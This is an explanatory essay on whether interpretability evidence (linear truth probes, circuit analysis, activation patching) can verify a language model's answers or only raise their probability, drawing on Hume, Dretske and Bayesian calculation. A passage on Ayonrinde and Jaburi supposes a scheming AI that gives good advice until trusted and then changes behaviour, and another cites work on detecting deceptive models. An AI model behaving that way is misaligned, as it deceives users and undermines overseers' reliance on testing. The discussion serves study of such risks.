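# Whether interpretability evidence can verify an AI system's outputs or only make them probable

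## The question and the terms it uses

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers a neural network stores (its weights) and the numbers it computes while it runs (its activations). Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the procedure the network learns, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Some of them have built detectors that read a language model's internal numbers and sort its statements into probably true and probably false. These detectors are attractive partly for practical reasons. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that checking every claim against outside sources is slow and expensive. A detector adds almost no computation to running the model. Its output is interpretability evidence, which is evidence about a model that comes from its weights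 or activations and not only from its inputs and outputs. It is disputed whether such evidence can ever verify a statement or can only make it more probable.

This report uses one example throughout. A language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, receives the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and continues with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Our example adds an imaginary detector that was not part of their study. It reads the model's internal numbers at the word "Austin", computes a score of 0.97 and displays "true". The answer is correct, but the person at the screen does not know that and has no atlas to check it. The question is whether the display verifies the answer for her or only makes it probable.

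### What the detector computes

A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing one input. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). The vector **h** is the list for the token "Austin" at one chosen layer.

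A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as truth, from **h**. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in **h** by its own coefficient, adds the products together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the total for "Austin" is 3.5, then p is about 0.97. The coefficients **w** and the constant b are part of the probe, not the language model, and researchers have to estimate them from examples.

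Obeso and colleagues did this for Llama-3.3-70B, among other models. They had the model write long answers full of names, dates and citations. A second language model with web search then marked each of these items as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information, and the researchers counted the last two labels as fabrication. They read the activations about 95 per cent of the way up the stack of layers and adjusted **w** and b to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy loss. For a single item, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the score that the probe gave to the correct label. A score of 0.97 for "true" costs about 0.03 if the label is "true" and about 3.5 if the label is "false", so confident mistakes dominate the total. They also added a term that looks only at the highest fabrication score within each item, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" the error may sit entirely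 in the last digits. (Their probe scores fabrication; the imaginary detector turns the scale round.)

The labels used to train this kind of probe contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues had a person label 50 items independently, the person agreed with the automatic labels 84 per cent of the time. When they planted 904 known errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the items they had left unchanged. The probe therefore learns to predict the verdicts of a fallible annotator with a search engine, which usually, but not always, match the truth.

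The probe is then scored on examples it did not see in training. One measure is the share of examples it classifies correctly at a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) got at least 80 per cent right on every natural-language benchmark. The more common measure is AUROC, which needs no threshold. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *area under roc curve* illustrates it with heart disease. Every patient who has the disease is paired with every patient who does not, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the sick patient received the higher predicted risk. For a truth detector, each pair consists of one true and one false answer. If two true answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the detector ranks three of the four pairs correctly (all but 0.6 against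 0.7), so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.87, and *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports figures between 0.767 and 0.863 for detectors of medical falsehoods.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks a whole collection of answers, not the chance that "Austin" is right. AUROC does not depend on how common true answers are, so *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported statements, uses it to compare collections in which 23 to 57 per cent of the items belonged to its probe's target class. The same study found that AUROC alone does not predict how much a detector helps once a system acts on its scores. The 0.97 on the screen can be read as a 97 per cent chance of truth only if about 97 in 100 answers with that score are true, which somebody would have to check.

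### Circuits and interventions

Probes look inside a network for a concept that the researcher already has in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart and try to find out what the pieces do. Reverse engineering usually produces a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour.

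For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found groups of internal features (patterns of activity that they could label with a concept) and named them "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Activity in the "Dallas" group promoted activity in the "Texas" group, and "Texas" and "capital" together promoted "say Austin". They drew a diagram of these links from a simplified copy of the model, and they accept that such a copy cannot support certain conclusions about the original. They treated the diagram as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model.

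The test was an intervention, which means changing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of one common type, activation patching. A researcher chooses a number M that measures the output, such as how strongly the model favours "Austin" over another city, and records M on a normal run. The researcher then runs the model again on the same input, overwrites the activations of the suspected components with values from elsewhere, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records M again. The difference between the two values is the components' causal effect on M for that input. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then gave the capital as "Sacramento".

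That is good evidence that the "Texas" step contributes to the answer. The same analysis also found a direct "shortcut" from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route, so the evidence doesn't show that the answer comes entirely through the "Texas" step.

### Three claims about one answer

The word "true" on the detector's display invites three different readings, and discussions of such detectors often slide from one to another.

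The truth claim is that Austin is the capital of Texas, a fact about the state's government that does not depend on anything inside the network.

The representation claim is that the model internally represents the answer as true. It needs more than a successful probe. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in performing its task, and it must be possible for the activations to get the property wrong. A probe that works on unseen examples meets the information criterion, and Harding makes the connection exact. Let Z stand for whether an answer is true. The information that activations carry about Z is

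I(Z; **h**) = H(Z) − H(Z | **h**),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about an answer before anyone looks inside the model and H(Z | **h**) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can never be smaller than that remaining uncertainty. So if half the answers are true, which makes H(Z) one bit, and a probe's expected loss is 0.4 bits, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits of information about truth.

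This quantity is an average over many answers. Harding argues that a single vector of activations carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and the decoding comes from the whole collection of vectors. The meaning of the 0.97 at "Austin" therefore depends on how the probe performed on other answers.

A probe does not show whether a signal meets the use criterion. Barez and colleagues explain that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Harding's test for use is to intervene on the activations, reducing the information about Z while leaving everything else in them unchanged, and see whether the model does its task worse. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the vehicle of a representation, here a pattern of activations, from its content, the condition in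 the world that the pattern represents. A probe may find a vehicle without showing whether its content is "this is true" or something that usually accompanies truth.

The mechanism claim is that the model reached "Austin" by a particular route, such as from Dallas to Texas to the state's capital. Circuits and interventions provide direct evidence about this claim. A truth probe provides very little, since it could give the same score whether the model made a two-step inference or recalled a memorised phrase.

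In the Dallas case, the representation claim and the mechanism claim could both be true while the answer was false. Suppose Texas had moved its capital to Houston after the model's training ended. The weights and activations would be the same, and the detector would still show 0.97, but the answer "Austin" would be false. In the California experiment, the step from a state to its capital worked properly, since Sacramento is the capital of California, but "Sacramento" is the wrong answer to a question about Dallas.

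### Three senses of "verify"

Researchers use the word "verification" for different activities. Obeso and colleagues call it "external verification" when a system looks up a model's claims in outside sources, which checks the truth claim. Barez and colleagues use "causal verification" for tests of whether a circuit is responsible for a behaviour, which check the mechanism claim. Three standards of success underlie such uses.

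To verify can mean to prove, which is to derive a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. The display does not prove that "Austin" is the correct answer. A proof would need a premise such as "every answer that this detector marks as true is true", which testing cannot establish. An AUROC of 0.87 means that some false answers outscored some true ones, and even a perfect result would cover only the answers in the test. The weights and the prompt determine the model's calculation, so anyone who carries out the arithmetic can prove that the model ranks "Austin" as the most likely continuation, but this does not prove that the answer is true.

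To verify can also mean to come to know. Knowledge doesn't require proof, since someone who looks up Texas in a good atlas knows its capital. But the belief must be true and connected to the fact in the right way, and philosophers disagree about what that way is. The person at the screen correctly believes that Austin is the capital. Whether she knows it depends on whether a score of 0.97 from this detector is a good enough connection.

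In engineering and law, to verify often means to satisfy an agreed standard. Suppose that the operator of a reference service accepts an answer if the detector has reached an AUROC of 0.85 on unseen examples and the answer itself scores above 0.9. With an AUROC of 0.87 and a score of 0.97, "Austin" passes, and the service can properly call it verified. In the Houston version it passes too. The same reading, under the same rule, then verifies the answer in the operator's sense and fails to give anyone knowledge of it. It can go the other way as well: a stricter operator who insists on a human check would reject the reading even if the person at the screen did know the answer. (What real standards demand of learned systems is a separate matter from this invented rule.)

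### Where the views part

There are four views of what the display can establish. The first is that internal evidence, however strong, can only raise the probability of an answer. The second is that verification requires a necessary connection, so that the answer could not have been false given the internal sign. The third requires only robustness, meaning that the answer holds up across nearby possibilities, the ways things could easily have gone differently. The fourth is that someone who understands how a network computes its output may be able to prove something about that output. Defenders of these views disagree about whether truth signals track truth or something that coincides with it, whether experiments can settle which mechanism a model uses, and whether reading what a model represents can show that its output is true. They also disagree about whether a high enough probability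 ever counts as proof, and how much weight to give the standards that courts, engineers and regulators already apply.

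## The view that internal evidence only makes an output probable

On this view, the word "true" on the screen raises the probability that Austin is the capital of Texas, perhaps by a great deal, but no reading from inside the model could ever do more than that. The case for the view combines a very general argument about evidence, which is nearly three centuries old, with a short calculation using a detector's error rates.

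### Hume on what experience can show

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his first *Enquiry* (1748), the philosopher David Hume divided everything people reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas, such as three times five being half of thirty, hold whatever the world is like, and denying one leads to a contradiction. A matter of fact can be denied without contradiction. Someone can suppose that the sun will not rise tomorrow, for example, so nobody can prove by reasoning alone that it will. However strong the evidence for a matter of fact becomes, it does not amount to that kind of proof.

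In Hume's terms, it is a matter of fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, while the network's calculation belongs with the relations of ideas, since the weights and the prompt fix the result by arithmetic. Hume pointed out that geometry can give the right dimensions for the parts of a machine, but we can learn the law of motion that the machine depends on only from experience. Similarly, arithmetic is enough to get from the prompt to a score of 0.97, but we can learn only from experience that answers with that score tend to be true.

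Hume describes what this experience consists of in a later section of the same book, *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*. When one billiard ball strikes another, he observed, we see the first ball arrive and the second ball move, but we never see anything that binds the two events together and makes the second unavoidable. Events "seem conjoined, but never connected". Similarly, a researcher who tests a truth detector has a column of scores and a column of labels, and sees only that high scores mostly sit beside the label "true".

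Hume argued that finding the steps between a cause and its effect leaves us with several successions of events to account for instead of one. In his example, a person decides to move an arm and the arm moves, and anatomists had learned that muscles, nerves and perhaps smaller things come between the two. A follower of Hume could say the same about the "Texas" features that Lindsey and colleagues found between "Dallas" and "Austin". Suppressing those features does show more than a correlation does, because it roughly tests a clause in one of Hume's own definitions of a cause, that without the first thing the second would never have existed. But the researchers still saw one event (they changed some activations) followed by another (the model named a different city).

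If nobody ever observes a necessary tie, it is puzzling that people believe in them so readily. Hume's explanation is habit. Someone who sees a collision for the first time can report only that one motion followed the other. After several collisions the same person says that the two are connected, although the later collisions contained nothing that the first one lacked. The observer has changed, by coming to expect the second event on seeing the first, and the idea of necessity comes from this feeling of expectation. The person at the screen could easily go through the same change. The first few times the display reads "true" she borrows an atlas and checks. After two hundred correct readings she stops checking, and by then it feels to her as though an answer with that mark has to be right. (Some philosophers reject Hume's account and hold that laws of nature really do necessitate their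 instances.)

In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a chapter of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume looked for a good argument to justify such a habit and concluded that there was none. Any inference from past cases to a new one relies on the principle that cases we have not observed resemble those we have. For the detector, the principle would be that scores and truth go together in the next answer as they did in the test answers. Deductive proof cannot establish this, because there is no contradiction in an answer scoring 0.97 and being false. Experience cannot establish it either, because inferring that a detector will keep doing well from the past success of detectors on unseen examples already assumes the principle.

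Someone might reply that the detector works because something inside the network produces true answers, and that the same thing will produce them next time. Hume anticipated this kind of reply. He granted, for the sake of argument, that every past success revealed a hidden "power" with a real tie to its effect. He then asked why anyone should presume that the same power is present in the next case, when the only evidence is that the next case looks similar. Appealing to past experience only raises the same question again. In the *Enquiry* he added that a thing's hidden nature might change while its appearance stays the same. The earlier example of Texas moving its capital to Houston fits this description, because the display would not change.

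Part of this argument is weaker for networks than it was for Hume's examples. He was thinking of things like bread, whose colour and texture we can see but whose power to nourish us we can't. Researchers can read every weight in a model they have access to, confirm that none has changed since yesterday, and run the same prompt again. So they have much better grounds for saying that the same mechanism is still there than someone looking at a new loaf does. But inspecting the weights would not reveal that Texas had moved its capital, because that is a fact about the world outside the model.

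A more serious difficulty is that the argument applies to far more than interpretability evidence. An atlas is also a sign that has accompanied the truth so far, so it doesn't prove that Austin is the capital either, and Hume gives us no reason to trust the detector less than the atlas. The argument even undermines the claim that an output is probably true, because if there is no non-circular reason to expect the next answer to resemble the tested ones, there is none to call it 95 per cent likely to be true. Hume himself wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* stresses that he accepted that we make inferences from experience and was asking what they rest on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives Peter Strawson as an example of the later philosophers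 who thought the question itself was confused.

Defenders of the probability view therefore have to take induction for granted, as everybody else does. Hume's argument then shows only that no reading can prove a matter of fact the way a mathematician proves a theorem. In his sense, even tomorrow's sunrise is only "probable". They still need numerical evidence to show that a detector leaves an appreciable chance of error.

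### How much one reading changes the probability

Suppose that tests of the imaginary detector have given two error rates. It displays "true" for 99 per cent of true answers, and it also displays "true" for 5 per cent of false ones. Let T stand for the answer being true, R for the display reading "true", and π for the base rate, which is the share of answers that were true before anyone looked at the display. Bayes' rule gives

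P(T | R) = 0.99π / (0.99π + 0.05(1 − π)).

The top of the fraction is the share of all answers that are true and marked "true". The bottom is the share of all answers marked "true", rightly or wrongly. Here is what happens to 1,000 answers at three base rates:

| True answers beforehand | True answers marked "true" | False answers marked "true" | Probability of truth after a "true" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
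| 90% | 891 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 50% | 495 | 25 | 95.2% |
| 10% | 99 | 45 | 68.8% |

The detector is the same in every row. When only 100 of the 1,000 answers are true, it marks 99 of them "true", but it also marks 5 per cent of the 900 false answers "true", which is 45. Nearly a third of the 144 answers it marks "true" are therefore false.

The rule is easier to apply with odds. The odds of truth after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 19.8 to 9, or 2.2 to 1. Certainty would require infinite odds, but finite starting odds multiplied by a finite likelihood ratio are still finite, which is why someone would say that a reading *only* raises a probability. The ratio is infinite only for a detector that never marks a false answer as true.

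When true answers are rare, a detector also needs a very low error rate to make an output highly probable. Raising a base rate of 10 per cent to a probability of 99 per cent means raising the odds from 1 to 9 to 99 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 891. A detector that passes 99 per cent of true answers could then pass only about one in 900 false ones. Supporting a claim that errors are that rare takes a lot of testing. Even if a test found no errors, Hume's question about the next answer would remain open.

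The person at the screen must also choose a base rate for "Austin". If she treats the prompt as a question about well-known American cities, the model is probably right most of the time and she is near the top row. If she treats it as a question that needs an intermediate step, the model's record may be worse. The answer belongs to both groups, and the detector's result doesn't indicate which base rate to use. The detector's error rates may also vary by subject. On obscure subjects, a model's false answers may look much like its true ones internally, in which case the detector would pass more than 5 per cent of them and 68.8 per cent would be too high.

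Even a high AUROC does not determine the figures in the table. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is the same for all three rows. Even AUROC and the base rate together do not determine the probability that an answer marked "true" is true. This display has only two readings, so many true answers tie with false ones, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore the average of the share of true answers marked "true" and the share of false answers marked "false", which is here (0.99 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.97. (That this matches the score for "Austin" is a coincidence.) Two other detectors could have the same AUROC. The first marks 94 per cent of true answers as "true" and no false ones. The second marks every true answer as "true" and 6 per cent of the false ones. At a base rate of 10 per cent, a "true" from the first detector is always right, while a "true" from the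 second is right 64.9 per cent of the time.

The display also discards information by showing "true" for every score above its threshold. The ratio of 19.8 is therefore an average over all those scores, from ones just above the threshold to ones close to 1. Someone who sees the score of 0.97 should use the ratio for that score, which could be higher or lower than 19.8. Finding it requires knowing how often true and false answers receive scores near 0.97.

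### Adding other evidence

She can combine the reading with a second test, such as putting the question to the model in several different wordings. Suppose the new answers agree with the original answer 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 8 per cent of the time when it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply, and the probability that the original answer is true rises from a base rate of 10 per cent to 95.7 per cent after both.

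The mistakes may well not be independent. A model that has learned a common error from its training text could repeat it in every wording, and the detector might pass it for the same reason. In the worst case, among the answers the detector has marked "true", the false ones agree across wordings as often as the true ones do. The second test then adds no information, and the figure stays at 68.8 per cent.

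Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument about AI safety in 2025. He thought internal evidence was worth having because its errors overlap only partly with those of other checks, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but he did not think adding it would make safeguards highly reliable. In an interview recorded in July 2025, he told Robert Wiblin that "mediumly reliably" finding deceptive AI would be incredibly helpful and that he wanted to make the "medium" as strong as possible. He recommended using a portfolio of methods. Wiblin suggested that one reason for the limit is that even if researchers understood 90 per cent of what goes on in a model, the deception could be in the other 10 per cent.

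Nanda gave an example of how easily people misread an experiment. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gave directions to the tower by way of Rome, so it looked as though they had replaced one stored fact with another. But if a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". That makes more sense if the edit had left the old record in place and added a new one strong enough to override everything else. Nanda thought the original work was valuable, but he concluded that several explanations often fit the same result and that it is easy to be overconfident about one of them. Someone who accepts the wrong explanation will also overestimate the likelihood ratio of any evidence that relies on it.

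Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected more from interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argued that developers need to look inside models because outward behaviour is poor evidence about a system that may be deceiving them. He compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He was encouraged that researchers at Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. He also cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams identified it, some of them making productive use of interpretability tools. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

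Amodei's forecast is much more hopeful than Nanda's, but it is still mostly about probabilities. The scan he described as a long-run aspiration would have "a high probability" of finding a wide range of problems. He also suggested that looking inside a model might let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and would help them set bounds on possible errors. A guaranteed bound would be more than a probability, but he presented these as things interpretability could make possible and did not claim that anyone had done them.

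According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but by 2025 he had moved from seeing a low chance of a very large benefit to seeing a high chance of a medium one.

Both men were writing about whether a model is safe, which is only loosely related to whether one of its answers is true. A scan could correctly find that a model has no tendency to deceive, and the model could still be wrong about the capital of Texas. Nanda's point about overlapping errors does apply to truth detectors, because it applies to any two tests of the same thing.

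### Explanations and track records

Everything so far treats the detector as an instrument with a record of past successes and failures. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) object to treating a model this way. If we know only a model's inputs, outputs and past accuracy, they argue, its answers are like an oracle's prophecies, and our reasons for believing them have nothing to do with their subject matter. In one of their examples, an AI system recommends a stock, and a sensible investor would want to know about the company's business, not only that earlier tips had made money.

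They think that networks can supply reasons of this better kind. Their Explanatory View is that a network that has learned to handle new inputs contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour in its computations over the representations it acquired in training. The researcher's job is to extract that explanation. They measure success by faithfulness. An explanation E is faithful to a model over a set of inputs D to the extent that the activations E predicts at each layer closely match the model's actual activations for inputs in D. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs, because explanations that predict the same output can predict different intermediate activations. For example, "it recalled a memorised phrase" and "it went from Dallas to Texas to the state's capital" both predict "Austin", but they differ in the activations they predict before that output.

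Ayonrinde and Jaburi give two further reasons for distrusting track records. First, no one can test every possible input, so an account based only on behaviour has to leave out large regions of inputs or lump them together, and it is likely to fail on unfamiliar ones. Second, the system might be working against its user. Unlike an ordinary instrument, a scheming AI system has a reason to behave differently once people depend on it. It could give good advice until it earned their trust, and the error rates from testing would then be the wrong ones to use in Bayes' rule.

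A Humean would ask how anyone knows that an explanation is faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that it would take a miracle for a theory far from the truth to make many accurate new predictions. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong. This may be a good argument, but it still relies on a track record of successful predictions, now as grounds for believing the explanation.

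Base rates matter here too. Suppose 10 per cent of the explanations researchers propose are faithful, and their test passes 99 per cent of the faithful ones and 5 per cent of the rest. An explanation that passes is then 68.8 per cent likely to be faithful, as in the bottom row of the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument neglected base rates and that later work repaired it, and they acknowledge that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to establish faithfulness. Their definition of faithfulness also covers only the inputs in D. An explanation that is faithful for ten thousand prompts about American cities may not hold for a prompt about Australian ones. To extend it, we need the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, for which Hume could find no support.

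Suppose, though, that the explanation is faithful for the prompt about Dallas. The user then learns that the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If she knows that Dallas is in Texas, she can approve that step herself. The step from Texas to Austin depends on whether the model has the right capital stored, which is what she wanted to find out. She wouldn't need the explanation if she already knew the capital, and otherwise she has to rely on how often the model gets capitals right. With a multiplication, by contrast, she could check every intermediate product if the explanation laid them out, because they are relations of ideas, and Hume accepted that people can prove those.

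In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume also gave an argument that would make even this kind of checking equivalent to relying on a track record. He wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so we should judge each piece of reasoning in light of how often our reasoning has gone wrong before. On this account, someone who examines an explanation and finds it convincing also has an error rate. The point is fair, but it is a weak objection to Ayonrinde and Jaburi in particular, because it applies equally to every mathematical proof.

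Their objection does establish that an explanation can show which record is relevant, and a defender of the probability view should accept this. Once the person at the screen knows that the answer depends on a stored fact about Texas, she can ask how reliable the model is on state capitals and ignore its record on everything else. She also knows what would make the answer wrong, such as a change of capital after training, which she could not learn from an overall success rate. In the scheming case, a faithful explanation might let her detect a change in how the model produces its answers before any false ones appear in the record. These advantages are large, and they all work by giving her a better base rate or likelihood ratio.

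One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own comparisons suggests that this is right. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class such proofs with the oracle because the listener gains no understanding of the matter, but the listener still has excellent grounds for believing the statement. So the lack of an explanation may be a good reason to say that someone doesn't understand why an answer is true, but it doesn't follow that their evidence for the answer is weak.

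## The view that a sign must be tied to its truth by necessity

On the second view, a sign verifies a claim only if, given the sign, the claim could not be false. A display that makes "Austin" 95 per cent likely to be right therefore does not give the information that Austin is the capital of Texas. The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out the best-known version of this idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Most of his examples are everyday devices such as gauges, thermometers and doorbells, but he meant the account to cover anything that can carry information, including neurons and computers.

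### Why Dretske asks for a probability of 1

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, repeats the book's central definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is some property of it, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of there being petrol, given the reading, is 1. The second half of the definition excludes anything the receiver could have worked out from k alone. Background knowledge can also let a signal carry more information. If a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square, and she knows that it could only have been on that square or one other, she has the information that it is on the other one.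 Someone without that knowledge learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

Information in this sense is therefore always true. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. In the Houston case, the display would not carry the information that Austin is the capital.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1, one of which concerns combining claims. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal that made each of two claims 0.91 probable would carry the information that each is true. But the probability that both are true could be as low as 0.82, in which case the signal would not carry the information that both are true.

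Another reason concerns chains of signals. Dretske endorses the xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. The imaginary detector is at the end of such a chain. Reference books record the capital, web pages repeat the books, training adjusts the weights to fit the pages, the weights and the prompt produce activations, and the probe converts the activations into a score.

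Suppose that a chain has ten links, that each stage has a 0.99 probability of matching the one before it, and that errors occur independently. The probability that all ten links hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. (The last stage matches the first slightly more often if a second error can cancel an earlier one.) With a threshold of 0.95, every stage carries the information from the stage before it. But if even one error spoils the copy, the information can pass through only five links, because the probability is 0.951 after five and 0.941 after six. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 allows ten links but not eleven, where the probability is 0.895. A chain of any length can meet a fixed threshold only if each link has a probability of 1.

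Dretske's remaining reason is that information ought to be enough for knowledge. Someone draws a ball, without looking, from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. She can't know the ball is red just from knowing what was in the bag, so Dretske asks why anyone would say she has the information that it is red. A user who starts with a base rate of 50 per cent and sees the detector display "true" is in almost the same position, since the probability that the output is true is then 95.2 per cent.

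A perfect record would not be enough for Dretske either. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* discusses an example from his book in which all of Herman's children have measles, but only by coincidence. Being one of Herman's children does not carry the information that a child has measles, because being his child makes no difference to catching it. Dretske makes the same point with a thermometer that reads 72°F. It carries information about the room it is in but not about a neighbour's room, even if both are at 72°F, because its reading would have been different only if its own room's temperature had been. A truth detector that made no mistakes on a thousand test answers could depend on whether the answers are true, as the thermometer depends on the temperature of its room, or it could have been right only by coincidence, as in the measles example.

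### Signals that carry only a probability

In *Probability and information*, a reply to Dretske published alongside Dretske's summary, Suppes objected that hardly any real instrument meets this standard. A counter for alpha particles misses some and registers others that aren't there, yet physicists still learn from it. Dretske had written that an attendant who looks at the pressure gauge on a boiler knows what the pressure is. Suppes replied that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads, because physicists had long known from the theory of measurement error to expect errors that they cannot trace or remove. He accepted Dretske's arithmetic about chains but did not think it was a problem, because people expect information to decay as it passes from one source to the next and allow for the loss.

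Suppes seems to be right about chains. Information is lost only if someone converts the probability at each link into a yes or no and discards the number. A receiver who keeps the numbers can multiply them and report 0.904 at the end. So Dretske's argument shows that the threshold has to be 1 *if* information is all or nothing, but not that information is all or nothing. The bag of balls is harder to dismiss, because most people would agree that the person doesn't know the ball is red. But she could still have some information about the ball, namely that it is probably red.

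Several philosophers have since tried to say what probabilistic information is. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* compares three of their accounts and separates two meanings of "correlation", which are how often a sign and a condition occur together and whether the sign makes the condition more probable. Suppose 90 per cent of a system's answers are true, and a broken display shows "true" for a random half of them. About 90 per cent of the answers marked "true" will be true, but so will about 90 per cent of the rest, so being marked "true" doesn't make an answer more likely to be true.

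On Nicholas Shea's account, a sign carries information about a condition if the condition is more likely to hold when the sign is present than when it is absent, for some common natural reason and within some region of space and time. The broken display fails this test. The detector with the error rates used earlier passes if there is such a reason. At a base rate of 10 per cent, an answer marked "true" is 68.8 per cent likely to be true, and any other answer about 0.1 per cent. Ruth Millikan also required that a correlation persist for a reason, though perhaps only locally. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini allow accidental correlations to count, but on their account the signal conveys less, and the display would carry only the information that "Austin" is *probably* true.

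Stegmann uses footprints to illustrate why the region matters. A certain footprint is very good evidence of quail in a forest with quail and no pheasants, but much weaker evidence in a forest that also has pheasants with the same feet. Similarly, if a detector's error rates vary by subject, the strength of the evidence it provides depends on the subject.

### Laws that necessitate

Shea and Millikan agree with Dretske that a run of coincidences is not enough. But they require only a reason for the correlation, while Dretske requires a law strong enough to give a probability of 1. Whether any law could do this depends on what laws are.

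In an earlier paper, *Laws of Nature* (1977), Dretske rejected the regularity account of laws, which most empiricists favoured. On this account, a law is a true generalisation of the form "everything that is F is G", such as "all metals conduct electricity". Laws summarise what happens but do not make it happen. The simplest version counts accidental regularities as laws, so if every sphere in the universe happened to be plastic, it would be a law that spheres are plastic. A more careful version counts a generalisation as a law only if it belongs to the best systematic description of everything that happens.

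Dretske proposed instead that a law describes a relationship between properties. The same year, Tooley argued in *The Nature of Laws* (1977) that relations among universals (properties and relations that many things can share) make statements of law true. David Armstrong developed the idea in *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983). He wrote a law as N(F, G), which means that being F *necessitates* being G. If being a metal necessitates conducting electricity, then an untested piece of copper will conduct electricity too. Armstrong thought that these relations were contingent, so the same two properties might not be related by N in another possible universe. Brian Ellis defended a stronger view, on which an electron repels other electrons because of what it is to be an electron, and anything that didn't repel electrons wouldn't be one.

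If a law ensures that an instrument shows a certain reading only when s is F, then the probability that s is F, given that reading, is 1, as Dretske requires. This probability does not depend on how many readings anyone has checked.

David Lewis objected that N(F, G) does not entail that all Fs are Gs. Psillos (2017) explains in *Induction and Natural Necessities* that "A" follows from "A and B" because it is part of that statement, but "all Fs are Gs" is not part of a statement that relates F-ness to G-ness, so the inference needs an account of how a relation between two properties controls the things that have them. Psillos points out that red stands in the relation "warmer than" to blue, but it does not follow that red things are also blue. Bas van Fraassen raised the same difficulty. Armstrong could stipulate that N is whichever relation guarantees that Fs are Gs, but he would then need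 a reason to believe that such a relation exists, and calling it "necessitation" doesn't provide one.

### Whether necessity helps with induction

Armstrong believed that necessary connections could answer Hume's question about why past cases are a guide to new ones. *Necessary connections and the problem of induction* (Beebee 2011) sets out his argument in two steps. First, all observed Fs have been Gs, and the best explanation is that being F necessitates being G. Second, if being F necessitates being G, then all unobserved Fs are Gs as well. The second step is a deduction, so the strength of the argument depends on the first, which is an inference to the best explanation. John Foster argued similarly that a necessary connection best explains why bodies have always behaved gravitationally, and that they will therefore continue to do so.

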